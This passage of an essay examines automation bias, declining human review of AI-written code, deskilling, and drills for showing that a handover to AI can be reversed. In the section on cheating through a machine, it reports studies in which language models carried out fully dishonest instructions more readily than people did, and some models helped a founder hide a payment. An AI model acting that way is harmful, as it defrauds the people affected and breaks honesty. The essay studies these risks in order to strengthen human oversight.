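Evidence from outside the laboratory is less alarming. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a trial in real clinics, where researchers checked whether doctors had copied a chatbot's assessments into their notes. A program did little better than chance at distinguishing the notes of doctors who had the chatbot from those of doctors who did not. This is good evidence against wholesale copying, but it doesn't show how the doctors would have handled a serious error, because the researchers didn't plant any.

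### A better machine and a worse reviewer

Automation bias can cancel out an improvement in the machine. Suppose an insurer's machine decides 1,000 claims and gets 50 of them (5%) wrong. A reviewer who expects errors catches 80% of them, so 10 wrong decisions reach customers. The insurer then buys a better machine that gets only 20 claims (2%) wrong. But the reviewer has come to trust the machine and catches only 30% of the errors, so 14 wrong decisions reach customers, four more than before.

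The number of errors that get through is

*N* × *p* × (1 − *c*),

where *N* is the number of cases, *p* is the share the machine gets wrong and *c* is the share of errors the reviewer catches. With the better machine, the reviewer has to catch half the errors just to match the old result. If she still catches only 30%, the machine has to get down to an error rate of about 1.4%. And if the insurer uses the faster machine to process 2,000 claims instead of 1,000, 28 errors get through.

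The catch rates are invented, and no trial above measured how a reviewer's attention falls as a machine improves, so it might fall less than these rates imply. Also, once the error rate drops below 1%, fewer than 10 errors get through even if nobody checks, so at some point the insurer could sensibly give the reviewer other work.

But the insurer can only know the machine has reached that point by measuring its error rate, which requires someone to check some claims carefully. The rate can also change when new kinds of claim come in. Having a fresh reviewer decide a small random sample without seeing the machine's answers would probably be more useful than having a tired one approve all 1,000. The formula also counts every error equally, even though fourteen small underpayments are better than ten refusals to pay for a heart operation.

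### How much work people now hand over

Large-scale delegation is easiest to observe in programming, because programmers' tools record who wrote and reviewed each change. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged in May 2026, up from low single digits before February 2025. According to HotHardware's *Claude Is Rapidly Building Its Own AI Successor*, a typical engineer there was merging eight times as much code a day as in 2024, though Anthropic admits that lines of code almost certainly overstate the real gain.

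The share of code Claude writes doesn't measure how much thinking people have handed over, because an engineer who decides what to build and has Claude write it has delegated something more like typing. In September Anthropic reported that Claude "led" 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, under human supervision, compared with less than 1% in February. That figure comes closer to measuring delegated judgement, but Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings. Both figures are self-reported by a company that sells Claude, and they describe a workplace far more enthusiastic about AI than most.

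*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a company that had told them to double their output, which they did. The study measured *pull requests*, which are proposed changes that a colleague normally reads before they join the shared code. The share reviewed by at least one person fell from 89% to 68%, while the share with an automated AI review rose from about 19% to about 84%.

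If the number of changes doubled while the share reviewed by people fell from 89% to 68%, people reviewed about 50% more changes than before. They still seem to have fallen behind, and the company kept pace by letting more changes bypass them. To get back to 89%, they would have to review about 30% more changes than they do now.

The usual sign of a bad change to code is a *revert*, which undoes it. Reverts per developer rose 1.4-fold while all changes rose 1.8-fold, so reverts did not become a larger share of the work. This is evidence that AI was not filling the code with faults that broke things at once, since programmers would then have undone changes far more often.

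A steady revert rate is much weaker evidence about faults that nobody has found. A security hole can sit in working code for years. Programmers may also fix a fault with a new change instead of undoing the old one, especially now that AI makes new changes quick to make. And somebody has to notice a problem before reverting it, but people were reviewing changes less often. He and colleagues make a similar point about the steady share of changes that the company accepted, since passing review means less once it becomes lenient or automatic. Human reviewers may also never have caught many serious faults, in which case the company lost little by skipping their review. To find out, it could have experienced programmers check a random sample of the unreviewed changes and compare the faults they find with those in a sample from before the rule.

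Reviewers at other companies are also paying less attention to code. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers 224 organisations that work on AI. People reviewed about 80% of the code changes that showed no trace of AI, and the share was typically about eight percentage points lower for those that did. Between early 2024 and June 2026, the number of review comments per thousand lines fell to 36% of its earlier level for AI-assisted changes and to 46% for the rest. The fall for other changes could mean that reviewers are too busy with AI's code to read their colleagues' code properly. Some of those colleagues may also have used AI without leaving a trace.

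AI-written code gets more attention than human code when somebody does review it. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations that found 11.8% more rounds of review for code written by AI. A study by He and colleagues likewise found about 9% more human comments on AI-written changes, which were also larger. Reviewers may be skipping the changes that look easy and struggling with the rest, which would be a reasonable use of limited time if they can tell which changes are easy. *On Autopilot?* (2026), a study of open-source projects, gives some reason to doubt that they can. Most changes that people made with AI closed without an explicit review. Changes from people with little responsibility for the code would seem to need more scrutiny than those from core members, but they got less and went through faster.

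Many reviewers now also use AI to help them review. In a survey reported in *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), 79% of developers used it to understand a change or guide their review, and 89% checked whether its comments were valid. Reviewers still had too much to review, but interviews suggested that this overload was why they had adopted AI reviewing, so it would be unfair to blame the tool for it.

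### Cheating through a machine

People sometimes have a reason not to check. A manager who asks for a certain result may prefer not to know how somebody got it, and using a machine makes it easier not to know.

In *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (*Nature*, 2025), Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues gave people tasks in which they could earn more by cheating, such as reporting the rolls of a die, and had them instruct a machine to do the reporting. An earlier version, *Experimental evidence that delegating to intelligent machines can increase dishonest behaviour*, reports that people asked for more cheating when they didn't have to spell it out, for example when they could set a broad goal or choose the examples from which the machine learned. This happened whether or not they had chosen to delegate.

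The difference is like that between telling a tax program "claim for a home office I don't have" and telling it "get me the biggest refund you can". The second instruction may lead to the same false claim, but the taxpayer never has to say anything dishonest.

When people wrote their instructions in ordinary language, they did not always ask for more cheating from a machine than from another person. The bigger difference was that language models were far more likely than human agents to carry out fully dishonest instructions. Explicit rules against the particular kind of cheating reduced this compliance but usually didn't end it.

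That removes a check most organisations rarely think about. A boss who wants false accounts normally needs a bookkeeper to write them, and some bookkeepers refuse or tell somebody. In the fraud test by Lynch and colleagues, some models helped a founder hide a payment and others never did, which suggests that developers can train models to refuse. Cheating on a die roll for small sums is also very different from fraud. People may cheat less when the victim is a colleague, or more when a lot of money is at stake.

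### Where the next experts come from

Today's reviewers mostly learned their trade by doing the work that machines now do. Bainbridge described the same situation in 1983, when former manual operators were monitoring automated plants. She reported a concern that the plants were "riding on their skills", which later operators couldn't be expected to have.

The first work a firm hands to a machine is often work it used to give to beginners. In a study published in August 2026, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen found no widespread loss of jobs to AI. But employment among 22- to 25-year-olds in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19% below that of their peers.

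AI is only one possible reason. Technology companies hired heavily during the pandemic and then cut back. Interest rates rose, which made firms more careful about hiring people who take years to pay for themselves. Some employers moved junior work abroad. All of this would have hurt young programmers in particular, even without ChatGPT, and programming is also one of the jobs most exposed to AI. Margondai and colleagues conclude that a wider shift from producing work to checking it is so far "barely visible" in labour-market data. A gap between young and older workers in the same jobs fits the AI explanation fairly well, but it would be more convincing if it appeared in exposed jobs that never had a hiring boom.

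Even if AI has caused the decline in junior jobs, the decline need not lead to a shortage of experts. Suppose an accounting firm has 20 partners who each serve for 20 years, so it needs one new partner a year. It hires four trainees a year, and one in four stays the ten years it takes to become a partner. If the firm starts hiring only three a year, the number of partners won't be affected for ten years. After that, the firm will be short one more partner every four years.

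The firm could make up that shortage by persuading a few more trainees to stay, and it might need fewer partners if AI does more of the work. A firm that stopped hiring trainees would have a much worse shortage, but wouldn't see the first sign of it for ten years. It would then need another ten years to train a replacement, unless it could hire one from a competitor that had kept its trainees, and there would be no such competitor if every firm had relied on hiring from the others.

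### Practising on purpose

Bainbridge suggested letting operators run the plant by hand for a short period in every shift. If managers found that laughable, she wrote, they would have to provide simulators instead. She knew of one plant where managers had to be present at night to stop the operators from switching the process to manual. She took this as a sign of how much skill matters to people, but the operators presumably got some useful practice too.

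Operators get almost no experience of handling failures in a plant that fails once every ten years, so the most successful systems may need the largest spending on training. A manager will find that spending hard to defend when nothing has gone wrong for years.

Aviation authorities partly accepted this. After the Air France crash, the BEA recommended that Europe's regulator require pilots to practise regularly flying by hand close to a stall and recovering from one, including at high altitude. Since 2019 the US Federal Aviation Administration has required airline pilots to practise recovering from a full stall in a simulator, and flying by hand with unreliable airspeed readings.

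More hours of hand-flying may not be enough. Margondai and colleagues cite research by Casner and others which found that pilots who use automation keep their hand skills largely intact but get worse at keeping track of the situation, working out what has failed and deciding what to do next. This qualifies Bainbridge's worry about manual skill, although she was thinking mainly of fine timing. It also fits Air France 447, where the crew handled the controls poorly but, above all, never understood that they were stalling. Hand-flying a routine landing every week gives a pilot little practice at understanding and responding to a failure.

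Exercises in diagnosing faults have to include some surprise. The BEA complained that airline crews knew the simulator scenarios in advance, so they never learned how a real failure affects their thinking. Trainers also can't simulate a fault that nobody has imagined, so Bainbridge wanted them to teach general ways of solving problems. She thought it ironic to train operators to follow instructions and then rely on their intelligence.

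Other trades could copy parts of this. A hospital could have its radiologists read one scan in ten before they see the AI's answer, which would keep them in practice and measure the AI's error rate. A software team could ask one programmer each week to explain a piece of AI-written code without AI's help. But airlines have stronger reasons to keep practising, because a regulator can ground them, licences expire and passengers are afraid of crashing. Software companies have deadlines to meet and competitors that don't hold the exercise, so if practice is voluntary, firms will probably drop it in the first busy month.

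### Showing that a handover can be undone

Most organisations would say that they could manage without their AI if they had to. The way to find out is to switch it off and watch. For the result to mean much, the test would need several features:

- The people who happen to be on duty should take it, including those who joined after the machine arrived. If only the veterans can cope, the organisation is still riding on their skills.
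- They shouldn't know the date in advance, or they will revise for it.
- It should last as long as a real failure might. A newsroom may need to survive an afternoon, while a hospital should plan for weeks.
- Somebody outside the team should decide beforehand which work has to continue and how many errors are acceptable.
- The organisation should repeat it every year or so, because a good result may only reflect skills that people acquired before they had the machine.

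Few organisations would keep up their normal output if they went back to working by hand, but they don't have to. The programmers whom He and colleagues followed could not produce twice their old output by hand, however skilled they remained. If they could still run and repair the company's existing software, the handover would be reversible in the sense that matters most. A hospital would fail this test if it couldn't treat emergency patients, even if its staff did everything else well.

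Switching off the machine tests only whether people can take the work back. To test whether they would know when to do so, the organisation would also have to plant errors in the machine's ordinary output, as the medical researchers did, and count how many its staff catch. The results could easily differ, since a team might run the accounts well by hand for a week after failing for a year to notice that the software was getting them wrong. Planting errors in live work is dangerous, so someone has to keep a list of them and remove any that reviewers miss before the work reaches a patient or customer.

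Some handovers are hard to test with drills. Moser, den Hond and Lindebaum, in MIT Sloan Management Review, fear that relying on machines could change people's morality in "perhaps irreversible" ways, and a week without software wouldn't reveal whether that had happened. A country also can't switch off its economy to find out how far gradual disempowerment has gone, but it can test individual parts, such as a tax office, a power grid or a court.

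A drill can also expose a dependence that nobody had planned. Rehearsing for a day with HAL switched off before Discovery left might have led somebody to ask who would look after the antenna that the crew's fallback depended on.
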